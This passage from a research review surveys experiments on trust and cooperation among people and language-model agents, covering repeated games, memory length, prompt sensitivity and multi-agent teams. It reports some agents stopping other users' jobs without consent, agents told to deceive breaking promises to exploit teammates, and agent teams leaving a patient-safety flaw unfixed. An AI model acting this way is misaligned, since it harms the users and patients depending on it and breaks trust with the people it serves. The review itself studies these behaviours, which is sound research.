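Transparency also produced a conflict between two strategies that both reward ordinary cooperators. One refuses to share with anyone who shares with cheats. The other protects unconditional sharers by refusing to share with anyone who would take from them. Agents using these two strategies take from each other because each correctly understands the other's strategy. Two firms could likewise fall out over how to treat a third, even if neither ever meant to cheat the other.

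Some pairs of strategies don't determine an outcome. When two agents each promise to share if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their promises. Claude chose sharing because it interpreted such strategies as cooperative in spirit. Two other leading models agreed with Claude's decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases. The choice of interpreter therefore made little difference, but none of the nine strategies was written to mislead an interpreter.

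The scoring also favours cooperation. The recipient gains about five times as much from a share as the dictator loses, compared with twice as much in the prisoner's dilemma above. Glass varied this ratio and found that cooperation survived as long as the recipient gained clearly more than the giver lost.

### One agent for everyone or one each

Firms could avoid the problem of trust between their agents by sharing a single agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one coordinator serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users competed for a shared resource, and teammates could message each other. The table gives the results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third shows how often the clinic both booked an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient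 who lost the slot.

| Task | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth task, involving group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

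Betrayal explains little of this gap. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its working context by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases.

In the computing task, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Even if interference raises the group's total, it could make a job's owner unwilling to take part again.

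The experiment shows the value of having all the information and authority in one place, but it doesn't separate their effects. It also assumes the coordinator is loyal. The four building firms would have to show a shared agent their order books and trust it not to favour one of them. Users in the experiment could not opt out, whereas a firm can decline to use a mediator.

Teams can get much of the benefit without merging their agents. For the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the check. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, above the 84% the coordinator achieved without them.

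### Mechanisms that never fail

In Tewolde and colleagues' games, software collects every payment due under a contract, mediators do exactly what they announced, and records are complete and accurate. No agent can return under a new name, and nobody disputes whether a move was a defection. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's programs always see the code their opponents are running, and Glass's players can't depart from their written strategies. These experiments test how well agents use a trustworthy mechanism, but not whether anyone can build one.

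The advantage of contracts depends heavily on reliable enforcement. If a court wouldn't enforce the contract in three dealings out of ten, and the agents learned this before playing and played those dealings as they did without any mechanism, the average score for contracts would fall from 80% to 58%. That is about the same as the score for repetition, which needs no court. The benchmark also sets no limit on the payments a contract can require, so an agent can promise more than it could earn.

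The agents also couldn't attack the mechanism. A model told to maximise its points could choose a move, propose a contract or vote, but it couldn't bribe the mediator or alter a record. Outside the experiment, a rival's purchasing agent might find such an attack easier than winning by the rules.

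## Experiments on broken trust between people

Psychologists have deliberately broken people's trust in a partner to see whether it would recover, which none of the experiments on trust mechanisms did. They usually pair each participant with a scripted partner that cheats at a chosen moment and then behaves well, so they know exactly when the cause of the mistrust has gone.

### Early and late breaches

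Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008), in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, had undergraduates play a repeated prisoner's dilemma by computer, 138 of them in a first experiment and 108 in a second. The partner was really a program that cooperated except for two consecutive defections, which came at the start, after five rounds, after ten rounds or never. The program then cooperated for 30 rounds whatever the participant did. With ten rounds left, participants learned when the game would end. The table shows how often they cooperated in those last ten rounds.

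| Rounds in which the partner defected | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| None | 88% | 83% |

In the first experiment, the effects of an immediate and a late breach differed by 0.75 standard deviations, which is fairly large. In the second, an immediate breach led to significantly less cooperation than any other condition.

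Missing evidence can't explain this difference in cooperation, because participants saw the partner's move in every round. The partner's overall rate of cooperation can't explain it either. By the start of the last ten rounds, a partner who breached immediately had cooperated in 20 of 22 rounds (91%), and one who breached late had cooperated in 30 of 32 (94%). Lount and colleagues conclude that people give first impressions too much weight. In the second experiment, participants' opinion of the partner just after the breach statistically accounted for the difference in cooperation, but their anger did not.

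After an immediate breach, individual cooperation rates varied almost as widely as they could have, given the averages, so most participants must have cooperated either nearly always or hardly at all. The breach seems to have left about a third of participants hardly cooperating, rather than making everyone slightly warier. Some of that third may not have mistrusted the partner at all. Anyone who retaliated for a few rounds would have found that the program never responded in kind and that defecting earned more. But participants in the first experiment rated the partner's trustworthiness at 4.6 out of 7 after an immediate breach, against 6.3 after none, so mistrust probably played a part.

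After a late breach, cooperation recovered within about five rounds. Distrust may have returned in the last round, when the partner could no longer respond. In the first experiment, 62% of participants who had never experienced a breach cooperated in that round, compared with 49% after a late breach and 53% after an immediate one. Participants who cooperated only to protect future rounds would behave this way. The evidence is weak. Pooling both experiments gives a difference of only 0.22 standard deviations, and the reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

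The damage from a bad start may also depend on what people expect. Lount and colleagues had participants read about the benefits of cooperation before they played, so an opening defection was a surprise. In *When Trust Backfires*, Vogt, Watabe and Komiya (2014) compared people with high and low initial trust by prompting them to feel more or less trusting, by measuring their disposition beforehand, and by comparing the United States with Japan. People with low initial trust were more tolerant of early defections, which can come from a partner who is only being cautious, but less tolerant of late ones. People with high initial trust showed the reverse, as Lount and colleagues had found. A supplier with a wary customer might therefore do more harm by failing on the twentieth order than on the first.

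### Promises, apologies and lies

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) also placed the breach at the start, and tested whether words could restore trust. In each of seven rounds, 262 participants could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, who would receive $18. The scripted partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also received a message falsely promising them $12. Before the third round, the partner promised to return $9 every time, apologized, did both or did neither.

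The next table shows how much each message changed the share of participants who passed the money, in percentage points, compared with participants who received no messages. The changes are estimates from a model that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the participants' decisions.

| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early lies only | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
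| Promise only | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Apology only | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |

Among participants who had heard no lies, the promise restored trust sooner than good conduct alone, but by round 6 good conduct alone had restored nearly as much. Although the promise cost nothing to send, participants may have thought it worth testing, since the next round would show whether the partner kept it. Among those who had heard lies, the same promise raised passing in round 3 by only about 7 points.

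Schweitzer and colleagues say that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". That goes beyond the data, because participants saw only four rounds of good conduct before the announcement of the final round, and the long-run figure is a projection from the fitted curve. The experiment also can't separate the effect of being lied to from the effect of losing more money. Deceived participants lost more because the lies at first persuaded them to pass the money more often, in about two-thirds of the first two rounds, compared with about half for the others.

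A partner who lied would have earned more at first than one who cheated without lying, averaging about $24 against $17 over the first two rounds. By the end of round 6, the partner who lied would have been behind, with about $40 against $43.

The finding that the apology failed is less certain. The apology included no explanation or offer of compensation, and Schweitzer and colleagues tested the two apology-only groups at a different time from the rest. Lount and colleagues point out that apologies had worked in studies where the breach came later in a relationship. *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) reports another trust-game experiment, which found a significant interaction between apologies and promises, so testing an apology alone may understate its potential effect.

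The design also made recovery easier than it often is. Participants who kept their $6 still found out what the partner would have returned.

### Learning about partners one didn't trust

In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) varied this kind of feedback. According to Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to hand each one €7.50. The money would grow to €30, and the stranger would either return half or keep everything. Participants thought 52% of the strangers would share, but 80% did. Handing over the money was barely worthwhile at the rate they expected, with an average return of €7.80, but the average return at the true rate was €12.

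Some participants learned a stranger's decision only if they had trusted that stranger, some learned every decision, and some learned none. Those who learned every decision became less cynical than the other two groups. They raised their estimate of strangers' trustworthiness to 71% and handed over the money 70% of the time. This supports the missing-evidence model of what keeps A from returning to C. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, a conference summary, says that the underestimation "vanishes" with full feedback, but the 71% estimate is still below the actual 80%.

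Nobody in the experiment had cheated the participants beforehand, so the experiment shows how mistrust of strangers can last but not how a betrayal starts it. The experiment could give full feedback only because the strangers had already made their decisions, whereas when a supplier gets no order, there is no delivery to report.

People may overcome distrust more often than their beliefs imply, because they trust strangers they expect to cheat them. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, review two earlier studies of this behavior. Participants in one expected 45% of partners to return money, and 79% did. In the other, they expected 59%, and 90% did. Based on the odds participants required to accept an ordinary bet, only 30% should have trusted their partner, but 64% and 56% did.

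Dunning and colleagues attribute the difference to a social norm, since refusing to trust someone implies that the person is dishonest. When a coin toss decided whether the money came back, so that refusing insulted nobody, the share who handed it over fell from 67% to 44%, even though the odds were slightly better. The norm also depends on how people see the situation. In two further studies, 63% and 56% of students trusted a partner in a trust game, but only 31% and 36% cooperated when the same payoffs were presented as a game in which both players chose at once. Rates of trust in Schweitzer and colleagues' game are therefore not comparable with rates of cooperation in Lount and colleagues' game.

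### When a defection might be an accident

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in most cases with a known chance that any move would be reversed. Players knew when their own move had been reversed, but couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. After each round, there was a seven in eight chance of another. The table shows the results from the last four games each person played, when cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost the player.

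| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Cooperated again after punishing the partner | 19% | 47% | 32% |

A first defection harmed the victim equally in all three conditions, but people overlooked it far more often when it could have been an accident. Many said afterwards that this was their reason.

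The results support the models of retaliation under noise, except in how players forgave. The forgiving rules in those models cooperate after a random share of defections, whereas most of the lenient players seem to have cooperated until they had seen two or three defections in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anybody used win-stay, lose-shift.

Leniency also earned more points when one move in eight was reversed. Waiting for two defections before punishing would have earned an estimated 29.7 points per game against the strategies people used, compared with 29.0 for tit for tat, 24.0 for permanent retaliation and 21.0 for constant defection. When cooperating was worth only 1.5 times its cost, constant defection did best. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues likewise conclude in *Trust as a personal resource* that trust works best as a conditional strategy.

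Even when the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost, 16% of people in the condition with the most errors defected in more than 85% of their rounds. Meeting a cooperative partner in one game did not make these players more likely to cooperate in the next. Fudenberg and colleagues compare them to players in a self-confirming equilibrium, since people who rarely cooperate have little chance to learn how partners would respond.

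Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016, according to FORRT's entry on the study. "Successfully" here means that they found a statistically significant result in the original direction, so the replication doesn't confirm the estimates for individual strategies.

### How much history to show

*Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested how cooperation changes with how much people can see of a partner's past behavior toward them. In groups of eight, 368 students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the stock forecasts. Partners were anonymous and changed at random every round. Before each move, the screen showed what the two players had done in their most recent meetings with each other. The number of meetings shown ranged from none to four, depending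 on the condition.

Cooperation fell to about 10% when people saw no record of past meetings, and was highest, at about 60%, when they saw two meetings. The rate with two was significantly higher than with none or four, but Ma and colleagues don't report a significant difference from one or three. The experiment had only about nine groups in each condition, so it gives weak evidence that two is the best number, though strong evidence that some record is much better than none.

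Longer records made both cooperation and conflict more stable. If a pair's visible record contained only cooperation, people were less likely to defect when the record was longer. If they had defected in every visible meeting, they were more likely to try cooperating when they could see only one meeting than when they could see two or more. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, short memories help end conflicts that a misunderstanding may have started, but in this experiment moves were always carried out as chosen. The students may have reasoned that if only one meeting was visible, a single cooperative move would give them a clean record.

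Theoretical work has not settled how much memory is best. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* finds that perfect memory increases cooperation, but the memory in its model is of players' own payoffs rather than their partners' actions.

### Applying the results to software agents

Most participants in these experiments were students playing anonymously for small sums. Software agents differ from them in ways that could make mistrust easier or harder to end.

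A program with an exact log can give the first two rounds the same weight as any others, so it doesn't have to repeat the students' mistake about early breaches. But an accurate record doesn't restore trust by itself. The students in Ma and colleagues' experiment had exact records, and showing them four meetings instead of two reduced cooperation.

An owner can immediately end an agent's distrust of a partner by resetting the agent's memory. In these experiments, people who stayed suspicious were always wrong because the scripted partners really did reform. But a supplier that has lied to a purchasing agent twice may lie again, so erasing the agent's memory of those lies could be a mistake.

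When 16% of people defect stubbornly, a cooperative player who meets one of them will usually meet somebody better in the next game. That would not happen if every firm ran a copy of the same stubborn agent. Researchers would also learn much less about agents in general from testing 138 copies of one agent than they learn about students from testing 138 students. But copies would allow a test that no psychologist can run on a person. An owner could give each copy of an agent the same history except for the point at which the breach occurs, and see which copies go back to cooperating.

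People trust strangers partly because refusing feels rude, and doing so gives them evidence about whether the strangers are trustworthy. An agent that acts only on its estimates of a supplier's reliability has no such reason to give the supplier another chance, so its owner may have to schedule test orders.

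## Experiments on broken trust between language-model agents

Researchers have tested how language-model agents respond to a partner that defects and then cooperates. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) also reports that GPT-4 rarely went back to cooperating after both players had defected.

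GPT-4 may have refused to cooperate for strategic reasons rather than out of mistrust. The game had a known end after ten rounds, so constant defection was an equilibrium. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 beforehand that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, as a player would to exploit a partner it did not expect to retaliate. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. In Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, people were also more forgiving when a defection might have been an accident.

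### Paying to check a teammate

It is easier to recognise mistrust in a game where nobody gains by cheating. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen put four agents in a simulated escape room that opens with a four-part password. Each agent knows one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

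- Pass.
- Pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently.
- Submit a password. A correct one frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it.

If nobody submits a password, the game kills one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score. Checking a teammate therefore uses up coins and time, while trusting a wrong answer can be fatal.

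Three of the agents ran the model under test, and the fourth was a script that gave right or wrong answers on a schedule Chen chose. The agents carried a summary of events from one game to the next, but nobody told them when the scripted teammate had failed. They had to infer it from conflicting endorsements, or from the death of an agent that had submitted a password. As a baseline, Chen ran each model without the summary, so it started every game with no record of earlier ones. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

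| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong only in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable teammate, the first four models cut their checking by 58% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini already checked little and cut its checking by 41%, but Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked.

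These figures count checks on the whole team, including the other two copies of the same model. Multiplying each total by the share of checks aimed at the scripted teammate suggests that, for each of the first four models, at least 70% of the reduction in checks came from checking the copies less. The agents seem to have learned both that one member was reliable and that the team's routine worked. One Opus agent wrote that the earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

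### Where suspicion fell

After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed a much larger share of their checks at the teammate that had failed. The share was 48% for GPT-5.1, compared with 7% without memory, and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 3%. GPT-5.1 made fewer checks overall than it did without memory, but it checked that teammate about three times as often.

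Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 aimed about a quarter of their checks at the teammate that had failed, the same share as without memory. Opus checked every teammate more than it did when that teammate had never failed, including those that had made no mistakes. If A's purchasing agent reacted like this to a late truck from C, it would also start checking B's and D's deliveries.

Sonnet made 2.19 checks per game after the early failure and 2.20 when there had been none, and aimed about the same share at the teammate. Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all checked more after the failure than with a perfect teammate. Chen describes Sonnet as similarly affected, but the figures don't support this.

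Chen also reports that trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Most models gradually checked less over the next ten games, but still more than they did with a perfect teammate. This doesn't necessarily mean the agents overreacted. Suppose an agent estimates reliability by counting successes and failures, starting from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Three successes in a row bring its estimate to 80%. If the first game is a failure, it needs seven successes to reach 80%.

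The agents also had an advantage over a wary customer because they couldn't cut themselves off from new evidence by refusing to deal with their teammate. They needed its part of the password in every game.

### When failures come together

Chen varied the timing of the failures and concluded that failures close together leave agents more suspicious than the same number spread apart. The table gives the average share of checks aimed at the scripted teammate in games where that teammate answered correctly. For comparison, the second column gives the average failure rate that the counting agent described above would predict for those games.

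| Games in which the teammate failed | Failure rate expected from counting | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 32% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 and 5 | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| 1 and 2 | 42% | 53% | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 51% | 59% | 45% |

Agents were far more suspicious of a teammate that failed twice at the very start than of one whose two failures were spread apart. Two consecutive failures in the middle had the same effect on Sonnet, but Opus aimed fewer checks at the teammate after those (27%) than after the spread failures (37%).

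Only the order of Sonnet's figures is evidence that the grouping of failures itself mattered. Chen argues that the models did more than count evidence, because spread-out failures caused less suspicion than two at the start, even though one of the spread-out failures was more recent. But an agent that only counted would also be slightly less suspicious after spread-out failures. Opus's figures rise in the order that counting predicts, though more steeply, while Sonnet's do not follow that order.

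Models also differed in whether a teammate's good conduct before a failure led them to check it less afterwards. In the last three games, Opus directed 39% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 55% at one that had failed in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite, directing a larger share of their checks at the teammate that had been reliable first. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because there were only ten runs for each failure schedule and five for the perfect teammate.

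### Deaths from indecision

The models that checked most often were not the ones that survived most often. In the games with failures, agents running GPT-5.1 survived 84% of the time and those running Gemini 2.5 Flash survived 44% of the time. For every model, most deaths happened because nobody had submitted a password, ranging from 68% of deaths for GPT-5.1 to 99% for Flash.

Flash's caution protected it from wrong answers. Based on the reported rates, its agents died from submitting a wrong password in about 0.6% of games, compared with 5% for GPT-5.1. But they died because nobody acted in about 56% of games, compared with 11% for GPT-5.1.

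Chen takes this as a warning not to require agents to check one another as much as possible. The warning applies where delay is harmful, as it is for firms that must order cement by six o'clock. How harmful it is in this game depends on the rules. An agent dies whenever nobody submits, and no agent can check and submit in the same round. If the agents could have waited safely, Flash would have done much better.

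No level of trust was best in every condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.79 coins with a perfect teammate, while Sonnet averaged 3.08. When the teammate failed in games 1 and 5, Gemini's average fell to 1.86 and Sonnet's only to 2.70.

### Longer records, less cooperation

Chen's agents shared a goal, so a failure could only be an error. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could gain by cheating. Copies of the same model played the prisoner's dilemma and the other three games from Tewolde and colleagues' main benchmark for up to 500 rounds. The agents knew that there was a 99% chance of another round after each one. The researchers varied how many previous rounds of moves the agents could see, from 0 to 80.

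In most settings, agents cooperated little without a record. A short record usually increased cooperation a lot, but a longer one reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 93% | 58% | 7% |
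| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, public goods | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Three of the 18 declines were under 12 percentage points between 2 and 80 visible rounds, and all three involved Mistral-7B. The other 15 were over 20 points, which is hard to attribute to chance even though Liu and colleagues ran each setting only three times.

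They call the remaining ten combinations immune because cooperation stayed at about 95% or more whenever at least two rounds were visible, except in one combination, where it sometimes dipped to about 90%. Immunity depended on the game as much as the model. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma no matter how many rounds it could see, but its cooperation collapsed in the trust game.

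Five of the ten immune combinations were in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents cooperated in almost every round, so their records contained almost no defections to forgive. The experiment had no forced errors, so it doesn't show how these agents would have reacted to a defection.

### What the record contained

A longer record also makes the prompt longer, which might confuse a model regardless of what the record contains. Liu and colleagues tested this in the trust game by keeping 80 rounds visible but replacing all except the latest few with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, but less when more of the real history remained. The length of the record therefore can't explain most of the collapse.

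However, the substitution did more than make the agent forget, because it also supplied false evidence that its partner was reliable. The agent saw two real rounds and 78 invented ones, and even a sensible agent would cooperate more on such evidence. A purchasing agent treated this way would be easy to cheat.

A fairer test of forgetting had an agent that could see the last two rounds play against one that could see the last 80. The agents differed only in how far back they could see. The table shows how often each cooperated in the trust game.

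| Model | Both see 2 rounds | Both see 80 rounds | Mixed pair: agent seeing 2 | Mixed pair: agent seeing 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 38% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 22% | 5% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 32% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 41% | 31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 6% | 32% | 13% |

In every mixed pair, the agent with the longer memory cooperated 10 to 28 points less. In four of the five pairs, its partner also cooperated less than it would have with another short-memory agent. One agent's long memory can therefore reduce cooperation on both sides, and shortening only the memory of A's agent wouldn't fully restore its dealings with C.

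This fits models in which a lasting record prolongs an old conflict. It is less clear that the agents reached this outcome by reasoning. In one game with 80 visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B noted that its partner kept defecting and decided to keep "mirroring" it, although the partner was another copy of the model that may have been doing the same. With two visible rounds, it had been willing to try cooperating to break the pattern.

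### Written reasoning

The agents normally wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Liu and colleagues repeated the games with agents that gave only their decision, and found that cooperation often held up better as more past rounds were visible. With 80 past rounds visible in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 100% of the time when it didn't.

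Across all 28 combinations at that length, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in 7 and lower in 4. In one of those 4, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 53% of public goods rounds with reasoning and in none without it. Without reasoning, several models made the same choice almost every time, so they may have been ignoring their partners rather than forgiving them.

The public goods game results without reasoning also look wrong at three visible rounds. Gemma-3-12B never cooperated when two or five rounds were visible, but cooperated 79% of the time when three were. Other models show similar jumps at three rounds, to figures close to their results with reasoning. Some runs may have been mislabeled, which would not affect the comparison at 80 rounds.

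Liu and colleagues suspected that long records made agents think less about the future. As the record grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer words about cooperation, such as "trust" and "mutual", while its use of words about danger and betrayal fell slightly. Counting words can't show what caused the agent's choices, so they also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. After this training, its cooperation with 80 visible rounds rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, which was not in the training examples.

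However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned mainly to cooperate. Two copies that always cooperate will do well together regardless of what they can remember. A firm would also want to know how the retrained agent treats a supplier that keeps cheating.

### Errors and messages

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), pairs of Gemma-3-12B agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the software reversed 10% of their moves at random. The agents were told that either player might take an unintended action. In half the games, they could also send each other a short message every round.

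In one silent game, two agents told only to maximise their own payoffs cooperated at first. In round 6, one defected deliberately, rather than because of noise, to "probe the opponent's strategy". The two then retaliated out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other punished it. By round 20, both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and the game ended in unbroken mutual defection.

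Messages made recovery more likely. After both agents had defected, an agent with these instructions returned to cooperation 9% of the time in silent games and 22% of the time when it could send messages. If the two agents decided independently, they would return in the same round only 0.8% of the time in silent games and 5% of the time in games with messages, but messages let them agree on when to return. In one game, two rounds of mutual defection ended after an agent announced that it was defecting but hoped to cooperate from then on.

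Talk was useful because these agents broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84%, but gained little from it in the two-player game. A deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points per round against an agent with neutral instructions, while two neutral agents averaged 2.33 each. The victim of a lie could respond by refusing to cooperate with the liar.

That defence failed in a game with four agents. Each round, an agent could either harvest apples from a shared orchard or clean up pollution that stopped the apples from growing. Cleaning helped everyone, so the others couldn't punish a liar without harming themselves. The table shows the average payoff per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

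| Other three agents | Deceiver, silent | Deceiver, with messages | Each other agent, silent | Each other agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told not to exploit anyone | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

The deceiver promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other agents cleaned more often when they could talk, which raised the group's total payoff, but the deceiver's payoff rose by more than the total did, so the other agents together earned less. Building firms that share the upkeep of a depot could have the same problem, because they can't stop a firm that only claims to have swept the yard from benefiting when the others sweep it.

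Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested one fairly small model and ran 15 games for each pairing in the two-player experiment. Stronger models would plausibly show effects in the same direction, but the sizes may be very different.

### How much depends on the wording

The same model can seem much more forgiving in one experiment than in another. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in every round when it could see at least one past round. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' version, even agents using the same model and told not to exploit anyone intended to cooperate only 28% of the time in games without messages, and 33% in games with them. In both studies, another round was likely enough to sustain cooperation between patient players. But the studies differed in their error rates, payoffs and instructions, so it isn't possible to tell which difference mattered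 most.

The format of a prompt alone can greatly change how often agents cooperate. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoffs, presenting this description in several formats meant to be equivalent. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time when the description was a plain paragraph and 23% when it was a descriptive bullet list.

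The next table shows the largest change in cooperation that each kind of rewording caused between two copies of a model, in percentage points.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the agent's description | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Framing of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Display of past rounds | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Playing against copies of themselves magnified the differences in three of the four models. Switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played a copy, but by an average of only 27 points when it played fixed strategies. An agent that is slightly more inclined to defect faces a copy with the same inclination, and each reacts to the other's defections. Liu and colleagues' main experiments also used copies of one model, so small quirks in their instructions could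 have greatly affected the cooperation rates.

These audits cast less doubt on comparisons within a single study. Liu and colleagues kept their instructions the same when they changed the length of the record, and the way past rounds were displayed had fairly little effect in the audit. Their finding that longer records can reduce cooperation is therefore more reliable than any particular cooperation rate, but different instructions might make the decline much larger or smaller. Ye and colleagues argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) that researchers should claim no more than such tests support.

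*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) estimated how much weight Gemini Pro agents gave to each other's profits in market games. The weight dropped to nearly zero as soon as a competitor departed from cooperation. In the fitted formula, the weight depends on how much the agent can observe, how many rounds remain and how far the competitor departed from cooperation in the latest round. Earlier departures don't count, so the weight recovers once the competitor cooperates again, apart from a steady decline towards the last round. This looks more like a short memory than a grudge, but Yao, Chen and Zhang note that their results depend on the model and the instructions.

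### Too little checking

Agents can also rely on one another too readily. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude agents with teams of nine running the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals at once, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

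In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The table shows how far the teams' safety scores fell below those of a single agent. For the sepsis task, the score is the share of cases caught. For the news recommendation task, it is the share of recommendations that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
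| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. No agent had lied or worked for a rival, but the teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished system, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they noticed it.

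Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average in the sepsis task. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the system reduced this gap to 18 points, controlling for whether anyone had noticed the harm reduced it to 17, and controlling for whether anyone had tried to fix the harm reduced it to 4. So more checking would probably have closed only part of the gap, because agents that saw a problem often left it alone if it was outside their part of the work.

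This analysis relies on another Claude model's reading of the agents' transcripts. The model already had each run's outcome when it read them, which may have influenced its findings. The same behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task.

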